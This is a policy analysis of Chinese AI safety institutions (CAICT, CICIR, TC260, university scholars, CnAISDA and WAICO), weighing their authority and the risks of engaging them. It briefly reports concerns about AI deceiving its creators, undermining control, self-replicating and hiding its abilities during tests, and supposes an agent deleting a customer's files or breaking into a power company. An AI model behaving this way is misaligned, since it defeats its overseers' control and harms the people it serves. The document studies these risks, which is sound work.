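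Searching for names instead can produce false matches. The Chinese delegation in October 2025 included a Li Wei, and someone of the same name ran CICIR's arms control institute in 2011. The delegate is listed as an executive of a semiconductor business, and the name is very common in China. Without the affiliation, a researcher could have wrongly concluded that CICIR attended.

Some of this secrecy is unnecessary. The National Committee's talks were off the record, yet the organisers published the delegates' names and a joint text without revealing who had said what. Other hosts could ask participants to accept the same arrangement. If some refused, the hosts could still list the organisations that sent people, which would show whether CAICT, CICIR or TC260 had taken part.

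## How they differ from university scientists as partners

CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, is useful for comparing the two kinds of partner because both work in it. Its eight members include Tsinghua University, Peking University and CAICT. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists neither CICIR nor TC260 as a member.

### How Chinese scholars built CnAISDA

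The fullest account, the Carnegie Endowment's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. The interviews were probably essential, since the organisers did much of their work in private. But the people most willing to talk to American researchers were probably those who had wanted the network, so the account may give them too much credit.

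A small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about catastrophic risks from AI in the late 2010s. In 2023 several of them signed public warnings with foreign colleagues. China then attended the AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, where the British and American governments announced the first AI safety institutes. Some of China's leading AI thinkers wanted their country to have one too.

In July 2024 a Party plenum called for "an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The plenum did not specify which risks it meant, but some people took the call as a sign that top leaders were interested. Several groups then tried to become China's AI safety institute. New organisations opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and more than one website purported to represent a Chinese safety institute. CnAISDA launched in February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris. It was a coalition, so the government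 did not have to choose one group over the others.

Three people linked to Tsinghua were especially important. Andrew Yao brought scientific prestige and had received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping. Xue Lan had chaired an advisory body to the science ministry that in 2021 called for AI to stay under human control. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, had years of experience in talks with American think tanks. She presented CnAISDA in Paris as the equivalent of foreign institutes, although its website did not mention her. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

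CAICT probably joined to gain an international platform. The network wanted foreigners to treat it as a safety institute, so it needed members who test models. Wei Liang, a CAICT vice president, was due to speak at the launch, according to DigiChina. Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI Institute, appears among the network's leaders on its website.

The other MIIT institute, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), surprised Singer and colleagues because it has little connection to AI. It coordinates industry bodies such as the semiconductor association and does testing for the military industry. They suggest that it may provide administrative support or be there to represent economic development among members who care more about safety.

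Singer and colleagues conclude that CnAISDA's main function is to represent China abroad. Its launch document proposes that safety institutes share good practice, with the UN as the central forum, and that scientists and governments set warning thresholds for AI systems that could threaten human existence. Its name also seems to suit different audiences, since "safety" comes before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

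At home, CnAISDA had no testing programme, staff or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. By October 2025 little had changed, and Elmgren and colleagues noted that CnAISDA still had no Chinese-language website. A foreign institute that proposed a joint test to CnAISDA would therefore have to run it with a member such as CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory.

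The Carnegie article also describes DeepSeek's absence from the safety commitments CnAISDA released in July 2025 as notable. A reader's comment below the article calls this misleading because the text was a plan for later work that no company had yet signed. Either way, DeepSeek had not necessarily withdrawn. It had signed the original pledge, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reported that five new signatories had joined the original 17 companies.

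### CnAISDA after its first year

CnAISDA has become more visible, but there is little sign that it has gained any powers. In July 2025 it organised the first main session focused on safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at China's planning agency, told the audience that institutions had set up the network with government support. According to Concordia AI, no official had publicly confirmed this before.

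A year later the network held a closed-door evening dialogue at the same conference. More than 70 people came, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore, and science officials from foreign embassies. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), a notice from Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua, lists four speakers, three from Tsinghua and one from Shanghai AI Laboratory. CAICT is still a member, but most speakers seem to come from the universities and laboratories. The participants also discussed what role safety institutions should have, so CnAISDA's role may still be unsettled.

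Paul Triolo, one of four contributors to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), sees a division of labour in China's AI safety work and thinks foreigners were wrong to look for a single safety institute. In Triolo's description, Shanghai AI Laboratory builds tools for testing advanced models, Tsinghua and a Beijing institute work out which risks to test for, and CAICT and TC260 contribute standards. But Triolo also found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release, and capable testers are much less useful if companies can refuse them.

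#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Two days before that evening dialogue, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which TC260 has since named in edition 3.0 of the Framework. WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founding members include Russia, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), but no major Western democracy joined.

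WAICO's members are governments and CnAISDA's are research institutions, so WAICO does not replace CnAISDA. They also have different purposes. Xi described WAICO as a response to the "call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). At the same conference, he offered people from developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. An official in Laos who wants training or computing power would look to WAICO. A British safety researcher, whose government is not a member, would probably find CnAISDA more useful.

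WAICO may still take some of the attention that CnAISDA used to get. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China points out in DigiChina's *Forum* that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance organisations were not very successful. She wants to see a broader range of members before judging this one. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society recommends that Western countries at least take part in WAICO's technical work on evaluation standards. If they did, they might well meet experts from CAICT and TC260.

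### Five points of comparison

| | University scholars | CAICT | CICIR | TC260 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom they can speak for | Themselves, and sometimes CnAISDA | The institute | The institute | The committee, through its documents |
| Listed signatories of the first four IDAIS statements | Many | Two, both in 2025 | None | None |
| Main expertise | Research on advanced models; AI policy | Testing companies' products | Foreign and cyber policy | Drafting standards |
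| Usual route to decision-makers | Advice and briefings | MIIT | Internal reports | CAC |
| Freedom to depart from the official line | Most, especially on extreme risks | Some, on technical faults | Some, on diplomacy | Probably least |

#### Whom they can speak for

The head of a semi-official institute can commit that institute, but neither semi-official researchers nor professors can commit the Chinese government. At CnAISDA's session in July 2025, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Concordia AI considered the warning significant because CAICT tests models and advises on policy. Yu could decide to add tests for this kind of misuse to CAICT's programme. However, CAICT left these weapons out of its main safety report four months later, so even a president's speech does not reliably indicate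 what an institute will do.

Yao spoke much more dramatically at the same conference in 2024, comparing AI to a new species far more powerful than people and saying that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". The audience had no reason to hear this as Tsinghua's position, let alone China's. But Yao also gave the opening remarks at the evening dialogue in 2026, on behalf of a network that claims to be "Representing China". When a professor has that kind of role, it helps to ask them whose view a particular remark expresses.

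#### Joint statements

The best test of the difference is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings where Chinese and foreign scientists agree on a statement and sign it. IDAIS lists the signatories of its first four statements with their employers. Nobody from CAICT signed the statements from Oxford in 2023 or Beijing and Venice in 2024, but Tsinghua professors signed all three. People from the companies Zhipu and ByteDance also signed the Beijing statement, which called for a ban on developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves, seek power or deceive their creators.

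Two CAICT employees, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, were among the 32 signatories of a statement in Shanghai in July 2025. Hu also works on safety governance for the AI Industry Alliance. Their participation was an exception, since nobody from the three bodies appears in the public records of the main unofficial dialogues on AI. The statement warned that some existing AI systems already show a tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them, and it called for mandatory safety evaluations and international red lines that outsiders could verify.

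Wei's and Hu's signatures are better evidence of their own views than of CAICT's, since four months later CAICT rated loss of control only a "medium-low" priority.

None of the four lists gives CICIR or TC260 as a signatory's employer or affiliation. CICIR has issued a joint text with CSIS about their cyber talks, but it did so as an institute. TC260 would find it difficult to approve a scientists' declaration because its members come from many ministries and companies, though an individual member could sign under a university's name. Tsinghua's experts have continued to sign, most recently in London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

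A semi-official researcher may find it easier to contribute to a jointly written report than to sign a declaration. Contributing commits a person to less, since a contributor might have written a chapter or only sent comments. Contributors to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* include Hu and another CAICT employee, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge.

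#### Technical knowledge

University scientists and the big laboratories generally know more about why models misbehave than think tanks and standards bodies do. At the 2026 dialogue, Yao presented his Tsinghua team's progress on automated testing of frontier models and named "long-horizon loss of control" as one of three main risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory trains large models itself. Triolo considers this a major advantage, because a tester who has built such a model knows how it works inside. In 2025 the laboratory tested 18 leading models for dangers such as deception and self-replication.

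CAICT has broader reach than university scientists, with years of results from Chinese products and regular contact with the companies that make them. A foreign team studying why a model hides its abilities during a test should probably start with a university or Shanghai AI Laboratory. If the team then wants twenty Chinese companies to use the resulting test, CAICT would be a better partner.

CICIR is a poor choice for either task, but it is more comparable to policy scholars than to computer scientists. Its closest university equivalent is Tsinghua's CISS, whose staff also work on security and foreign policy. Many of the "university scientists" whom foreigners meet at AI dialogues are policy scholars of this kind.

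#### Route to decision-makers

Some academics can reach very senior leaders. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later he publicly warned that AI in control of its own training could develop beyond what people can predict or control. It is unclear whether he told the Politburo the same thing. That summer Yao joined the Canadian computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton at a meeting with Shanghai's Party secretary, who is a Politburo member. A foreign scientist would struggle to get such a meeting through CAICT.

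CAICT's contacts are less senior but more regular, and closer to the people who write rules. A deputy head of MIIT's science and technology department was a guest at the February 2026 plenary of the AI Industry Alliance, which CAICT leads. A former MIIT vice minister chairs the Alliance's strategic committee, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026).

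University scientists' access to leaders also does not guarantee influence over policy. Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that Chinese academics were debating AI governance intensely but much of the debate seemed to have little effect on policy, while the CAC kept its influence through TC260 and the yearly Framework. A professor may meet a leader for an hour and never hear what came of it, whereas a TC260 drafter who likes a foreign idea can propose a clause, although someone else may remove it.

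#### Freedom to depart from the official line

Around President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, two Tsinghua scholars and one from Fudan University published essays on AI and relations with the United States. AI Safety in China summarises them alongside the CICIR essay from the same week.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua says the idea of an "AI race" hides shared dangers and adds to mistrust. Xiao considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and proposes starting with narrow tasks, such as comparing safety evaluations and working through scenarios together. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, wants to extend the agreement on human control over nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and to add detailed procedures for assessing risk, but considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Cai Cuihong of Fudan argues that each country may make both less secure by seeking safety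 in a technological lead. Cai favours exchanging methods for testing models, but says China would not accept rules set by the United States alone.

The professors are more specific than CICIR but not obviously more independent. None of them criticises a Chinese AI policy in these summaries. CICIR may be further from the official line on one point, because it claims that only China and the United States can lead the world to effective governance. Cai insists that AI governance must not become a closed club and must include developing countries, which is much closer to what Beijing says at the UN and WAICO.

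There is better evidence of academic freedom on extreme risks. Yao spoke about the elimination of humanity in July 2024. Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically came two years later, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the research institute MERICS in DigiChina's *Forum*. A Tongji University scholar has also argued that China should treat existential risk from AI as a national security issue, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. These scholars were ahead of the leadership, but the subject was not forbidden, since TC260 included loss of control in the Framework two months after Yao's speech.

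Semi-official experts can also be frank within their own field, as CAICT was about Chinese coding models, but none has publicly gone as far as Yao.

### Dealing with an institute linked to the MSS

CICIR very likely belongs to the MSS, and people disagree about whether foreigners should discuss AI with it. The dispute mainly concerns intelligence collection, scripted messages and access to power.

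One argument for avoiding CICIR is that it probably belongs to an intelligence ministry, which exists to collect information, and that it writes internal reports for the government. A visitor who casually mentions how well an unreleased model finds software flaws has told CICIR something useful. This worry rests mostly on the institute's probable ownership. The public evidence that its researchers have gathered intelligence abroad is little more than one doubtful newsletter story.

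The evidence of scripted messages is better. At the 2017 cyber talks the Chinese side referred the Americans to official documents, and in May 2026 CICIR published Xi's summit phrase a day before he used it. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations predicts that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. If he is right, an MSS institute is unlikely to be more open than the government. But McGuire is writing about official negotiations, and even he supports a narrow dialogue combined with strict export controls.

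People who favour meeting CICIR can cite some of the same evidence. An institute that knows the president's phrase in advance is close to power, and its internal reports may reach people who would never read a foreign scientist's paper. Officials from both governments also attended its cyber talks with CSIS. The Americans presumably had a good idea whom they were meeting and thought the talks worthwhile.

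The possibility of AI incidents strengthens this argument. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, the MSS would probably help judge whether it was an attack. Its minister, Chen Yixin, already writes about American models as a threat to China's infrastructure. It would help if his analysts had already heard how such an accident could happen and what evidence the Americans could provide.

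Sceptics reasonably reply that no outsider can check what CICIR passes on. Its report might describe a proposal for safety tests as an American plan to slow China down. Foreigners can also discuss foreign policy with Tsinghua's CISS, which has no comparable link to the MSS. But a Tsinghua professor may also report to the government after a meeting, and the Americans at the CSIS talks had coordinated their exercises with their own government. Choosing a university reduces the risk of sharing information with Chinese intelligence but does not remove it.

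On balance, the link is a good reason to limit what people tell CICIR, but a weaker reason to refuse all contact. A researcher could safely explain a published safety policy or discuss how two governments should report an accident, but should not share unpublished test results, successful jailbreaks or details of vulnerabilities. This limit rules out most technical work, where CICIR has little to offer anyway.

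Avoiding the MSS still leaves some legal problems. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfer. The academy is a member of CnAISDA, and its founding chairman signed the first three IDAIS statements. Elmgren and colleagues explain that the listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but its exact limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI. An American who wants to run experiments with the academy should ask a lawyer first.

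### Universities as state institutions

There is a strong case that this comparison is misleading, because Chinese universities belong to the state too. Singer and colleagues note that university presidents are generally Party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national goals. Xue Lan advises the State Council. TC260 thanked universities for contributing to edition 2.0 of the Framework, and Ren Kui of Zhejiang University helped draft the binding standard on labelling AI-generated content.

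Universities sometimes present themselves as national voices too, in language that a think tank such as CICIR could use. At the 2026 World AI Conference, Fudan's vice president, Chen Zhimin, introduced a series of reports that would show the "perspective and stands of China and the Global South", according to CGTN's *World AI Conference*.

Universities and state-affiliated institutes both belong to the state, but they do different jobs for it. Scholars often tell the government what it should do next, and they disagree with each other in public. In April 2026, law scholars at Nanjing University became the third group of Chinese experts to publish their own draft of an AI law, according to AI Safety in China. Around the same time, CAICT, an institute under MIIT, was exploring a centre to provide ethics reviews, which would help implement an existing regulation. MIIT can expect that sort of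 work from its own institute, but it has much less reason to expect it from a law professor in Nanjing, who is free, within limits, to argue that the regulation is bad.

Professors signed three joint statements before anyone from CAICT signed one, which also suggests a real difference. The reason might be invitations, since scientists organised the meetings and tended to invite people they knew. CAICT might also have been cautious at first, then less so as official language about AI risk became stronger. An organiser could find out fairly easily by inviting all three bodies to the next meeting and recording who declined.

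Individuals can be harder to classify than their employers. Fu Ying works with a university but spent a career as a diplomat, and may understand the leadership's thinking better than most people at CAICT. Wei Kai works for a ministry's institute, helps to lead CnAISDA and signed a scientists' warning about deceptive AI. Before a meeting, it is more useful to know who can give a person instructions on the subject and who will read the notes afterwards than whether the person is affiliated with a university.

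## How much authority their statements carry

Knowing how Chinese institutes reach decision-makers helps in judging who will read the notes after a meeting. Scholars have studied these channels since the 1980s, but mostly for foreign-policy institutes, so their work is quite informative about CICIR and much less so about CAICT and TC260. The influence of those two bodies is easier to follow through standards and tests.

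### Channels to the leadership

Two articles in the same 2002 issue of *The China Quarterly* are still a good place to start. Shambaugh, in *China's International Relations Think Tanks*, drew on contacts with the institutes since 1983, on interviews and on the institutes' own brochures. Glaser and Saunders, in *Chinese Civilian Foreign Policy Research Institutes*, drew on their dealings with hundreds of Chinese analysts, officials and scholars. They identified six channels of influence, in rough order of importance:

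1. Internal reports, which can include classified information and recommend policies.
2. Small policy meetings, where analysts brief officials.
3. Informal consultations, in which an official asks a trusted analyst for advice.
4. Internal conferences, whose organisers send reports up to policymakers.
5. Appearances in Chinese or foreign media.
6. Academic articles and books, which usually leave out detailed recommendations.

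Foreigners can normally see only CICIR's essays and articles, so most of them judge it by its weakest means of influencing policy.

CICIR had unusually good access to the stronger channels. It sent the leadership a daily foreign intelligence brief, usually a page or two on the day's most important event, and Glaser and Saunders knew of no other institute that did so. CICIR also prepared background papers for the foreign trips of every member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership. Its researchers could read diplomatic cables and reports of summit meetings. Even so, a report's influence depended on its subject and on whether a leader's staff drew attention to it.

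Some institutes also draft official documents. Shambaugh learned in interviews that the Institute of Taiwan Studies was largely responsible for drafting the government's 2000 white paper on Taiwan. The foreign ministry sometimes commissioned papers from professors when it thought they knew more than the researchers at its own institute. Whoever drafts a white paper probably has far more influence than an essayist, but readers may never learn who drafted it.

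Information from foreigners travels through the same system. Shambaugh once gave a talk at a research centre of the news agency Xinhua. When he visited a centre with military ties the next day, its staff already had a full typed record of the talk, marked for internal reference. A foreigner who speaks about AI at a Chinese institute should expect their remarks to circulate in a similar way.

Shambaugh also explains how CICIR could have worked through the Cultural Revolution and yet opened in 1980. It became an institute in 1965, and in 1980 it received permission to meet foreigners, which made it easier to collect intelligence.

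### Claims of influence

The main weakness of these studies is that much of their evidence comes from people who would like to be influential. Participants in unofficial talks among Americans, Chinese and Taiwanese told Glaser and Saunders that a Chinese vice-premier had read their reports and that the reports had affected critical decisions. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the first report to reach China's leaders apparently came from a military academy, which called the attack deliberate. The academy's analysts believed that reporting first had shaped the leaders' response, and they may have been right, but the leaders could have reached the same conclusion without the report.

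The two articles also give different impressions of CICIR's influence. Shambaugh thought it had been falling since the mid-1990s, because good senior analysts had retired or died and the foreign ministry had become more powerful. Glaser and Saunders counted CICIR among the institutes that still had influence through their official channels. Both could be true, since leaders may have kept receiving CICIR's papers while paying them less attention. More interviews with analysts would not settle this, because analysts often don't know what anyone did with the papers they sent.

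Glaser and Saunders also write that Chinese analysts are more likely to deliver a prepared message at formal meetings, especially with officials present, and that private conversations are a better guide to what they really think. If a CAICT engineer reads out a statement beside an MIIT official, the exact wording may reveal something about the ministry's policy. If the same engineer says over dinner that the safety tests are too easy, that is probably a sincere opinion, but it is poor evidence that MIIT will change the tests.

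### Tracing an idea through texts

Later research reaches similar conclusions. Morrison, in *China's Foreign Policy Research Institutes*, found clear examples of influence on major policies under Xi's two predecessors, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, was more cautious, writing that semi-official actors "appear to have an increasing influence" on policy.

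A newer method relies less on what analysts claim about themselves. In *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?*, Mokry (2025) traced when ideas moved from experts' writing into official rhetoric. She concluded that influence depends on how close experts are to the state and how clearly the state signals that it wants their advice. For example, institutes under the Shanghai and Guangdong authorities influenced Beijing's position on reforming global economic governance, although they were fairly distant from the central government, which had told its agencies in 2015 to make more use of think tanks.

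University scholars had the opposite experience. After a speech by Xi in 2016, the authorities tightened control of universities and restricted travel, publications and meetings with foreigners. Mokry takes this as a sign that the state wanted less of their expertise, though some scholars with close official ties remained influential. AI may be an exception, since the Politburo asked a university scientist to brief it on the subject in 2025.

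Mokry's method also has a weakness, because an official may repeat an expert's idea without having got it from the expert. One of her cases is a professor who argued in 2016 that China should offer widely applicable solutions to international problems, five years before Beijing began launching its "global initiatives". Many other people could have made such a general suggestion in that time. Internal reports might show who made it first, but outsiders cannot read them.

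#### From TC260 to Xi

The same method can be applied to loss of control. TC260 wrote about the risk almost two years before Xi said, in July 2026, that AI should always remain under human control. Two months after his speech, TC260 put almost the same words into edition 3.0 of the Framework. Xi may have picked up the concern from the experts, and the drafters may then have taken their wording from him.

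In the same speech, according to The Straits Times, Xi told the authorities to pay close attention to "intrinsic and derivative risks". TC260's Framework has those two classes of risk and a third, application risks, while the report CAICT published that January has only the two. A speechwriter working from the Framework might well have mentioned application risks too.

This evidence is not enough to credit CAICT. Both bodies already used these terms, the English translation may hide differences, and a speech need not list every category. The vocabulary probably came from one of the technical institutes around the CAC and MIIT, but it is impossible to tell which.

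### Rival readings of the Framework

Analysts disagree about whom the Framework is for and why the CAC wants a new edition each year. Most were writing about editions 1.0 or 2.0, so 3.0 is a useful test of their views.

#### A domestic roadmap

Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment think edition 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience. They point to the standards that followed edition 1.0 and to TC260's decision to release edition 2.0 at China's Cybersecurity Week, although the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later. At the UN, China instead presented an initiative on using AI throughout the economy.

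They also give evidence against their view, including the official English translations and the Framework's link to China's Global AI Governance Initiative. In edition 2.0, TC260 also wrote of promoting consensus "among governments" and called for some international cooperation, such as sharing information on AI threats.

Edition 3.0 mostly supports the Carnegie view. TC260 released it at the opening of Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, a provincial capital. The release notice carried by Xinhua links the first two editions to the Global AI Governance Initiative but describes the third as a response to new trends and challenges. In the new preface, TC260 does not mention the Initiative and states its aim as "practical consensus" (实践共识) on preventing and managing risks.

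The document still includes an English translation, which at about 80 pages is longer than the Chinese original. But the translation's table of contents calls the same class of risk "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another, and misspells "management". Diplomats preparing a text for foreign governments would probably have checked it more carefully.

One part of the roadmap theory needs adjusting because TC260 had already made risk grading and AI agents priorities for its standards work in April 2026, five months before it published appendices on both. On these subjects, the Framework partly describes work that was already under way. It is still a good guide to future standards but may not cause them.

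#### A way to keep influence without new law

Geopolitechs has a more bureaucratic explanation, which is that the yearly updates let the CAC stay influential without hurrying to issue new binding rules.

Edition 3.0 fits this explanation well in some respects. The CAC guided the drafting, and the notice on Xinhua's website came from the CAC's social media account. MIIT is also active in AI standards, so the CAC has good reason to remind everyone that it is in charge of AI safety.

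The part of the theory about avoiding new law is now less convincing. In 2026 the CAC issued binding rules on AI companions and signed the joint opinions on agents. A senior foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. The CAC evidently uses the Framework alongside binding rules. The rest of the theory is hard to disprove, because almost anything a regulator publishes could help it stay influential.

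#### A diplomatic message

Some foreign readers treat the Framework as a statement from the Chinese government. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), the researcher Gabriel Wagner sees "more common ground than people might assume" between the Chinese government and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had just called for slower AI development. The article cites the Framework's edition 3.0 as evidence of this common ground.

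TC260 clearly wrote some passages with foreign readers in mind, such as those on export controls and the World AI Cooperation Organization. China Daily presented the document to English readers as the government's own.

The AI talks in New York probably had no effect on when TC260 released the document. It came out six days before them, but all three editions were released between 9 and 15 September. The foreign ministry's own reply to Amodei was also much less friendly than the Framework. The ministry warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. The Framework contains diplomatic messages, but it also has a long appendix on managing the risks of agents, which a diplomatic document would hardly need.

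#### A yardstick for regulators

The law scholar Wen Yuheng gave the most practical interpretation. Wen told CCTV News, part of the state broadcaster, that regulators can use the voluntary Framework as a ruler to measure companies. Wen also thought that companies that follow it would earn more trust from customers.

Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files, and a regulator asks the developer what went wrong. Edition 3.0 warns about agents with excessive permissions, so the regulator could reasonably ask why this agent had permission to delete anything. The developer would have broken no rule in the Framework, but would struggle to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

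Edition 3.0 suits this purpose because it gives separate advice for development, deployment, operation and use, though many of its passages are too general to measure anything against. A regulator can check whether an agent needs approval before it deletes a file, but would struggle to check whether a company has done enough to prevent "loss of control". Wen does not work for a regulator, and the interview gives no example of one using the Framework this way.

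Wen's view is compatible with the Carnegie one, since a regulator could use the document as a yardstick while TC260 turns parts of it into standards. The CAC could gain influence from both. The disagreement is about the document's main audience, which the evidence suggests is Chinese companies and officials.

### Grading four texts from 2026

The table applies the four questions about authority to four texts from 2026.

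| Text | Binds anyone? | Government's position? | Helps to predict policy? | Can its authors commit the state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry on an AI dialogue, 19 May | Not legally; it creates no specific duties | Yes; the spokesman speaks for the government | Yes on whether talks would happen, little on their content | Yes, in part; he was reporting what Xi had agreed |
| Framework 3.0 on loss of control, September | No; it is voluntary | Largely; the CAC guided it and Xi had said much the same | Fairly well on agents, poorly on extreme risks | No; TC260 does not negotiate |
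| CICIR's essay, 13 May | No | No on AI; yes on one phrase that Xi used | Well on the tone of the summit, weakly on AI | No; a research group wrote it |
| CAICT's safety report, January | No | No; it is an institute's advice to industry | Fairly well on tests and MIIT's standards | No; CAICT can commit only itself |

The ministry made its announcement in reply to a reporter's question. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, briefly confirmed the two presidents' agreement, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

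The talks took place four months after the announcement, though there had been some reason to doubt that much would happen. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called the long gap since the previous official talks "remarkable". Even in September, the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) argued that recent engagement had "yielded little other than frustration".

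The Framework's passage on loss of control is harder to grade because its sentences differ in authority. The sentence about keeping AI under human control matches Xi's words, so an official would be unwise to contradict it in public. No leader is known to have endorsed the measures that TC260 lists under the same principle, and the list does not assign them to specific agencies. A foreign negotiator could quote the sentence on human control as China's position but should describe the rest as TC260's proposal.

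The parts of CICIR's essay also differ in authority. The foreign ministry used the essay's central phrase the next day, according to Xinhua's *China says ready to work with U.S. to translate new vision* (2026), but this does not make the rest of the essay official. In the abstract, CICIR says it set up the research group to consider how the two countries might build such a relationship, which is how an institute would normally describe a proposal.

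This kind of timing has a precedent. Before Jiang Zemin's 1997 summit with President Clinton, Chinese specialists on America argued for a "constructive strategic partnership", and Glaser and Saunders found that leaders were more receptive because they wanted the summit to succeed. CICIR may have hoped for a similar effect in 2026.

CAICT begins the preface to its report with the State Council's policy of spreading AI through the economy. CAICT did not write that policy, but its work for MIIT's AI standards committee makes it well placed to say what the ministry will expect of companies. The report is much less useful for predicting what Chinese diplomats will propose.

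### Two common mistakes

#### Treating an essay as policy

A European official might read CICIR's claim, in an essay, that only China and the United States can lead the world on AI governance. Because the institute has links to the MSS and Xi used the essay's central phrase, the official might warn colleagues that Beijing now wants to settle the rules with Washington and bypass the UN.

In September, a reporter asked Guo whether the China-US dialogue would be enough for global AI governance. Guo replied that China supports the UN as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

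The official wrongly assumed that the whole essay was authoritative because one part was. It would have been better to check whether the foreign ministry or Xi had also made the claim about leadership. If they had not, the official could still have accurately told colleagues that CICIR's America specialists were making it just before an important summit.

#### Ignoring a voluntary document

In March 2024, TC260-003 had no legal force, but companies needed it to register a chatbot. A year later the authorities issued a national standard based on it.

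A company reading edition 3.0 today could make the same mistake with the sections on agents and risk grading. Developers can already follow much of the advice, for example by limiting an agent's permissions, and would be sensible to start before a standard appears.

But not every voluntary text becomes a rule. An early draft of TC260-003 included long-term risks, but the draft national standard left them out. The call in edition 3.0 for consensus norms on catastrophic risks could also be dropped. Foreign researchers who want such norms would do better to offer TC260 a draft than to wait for it to write one.
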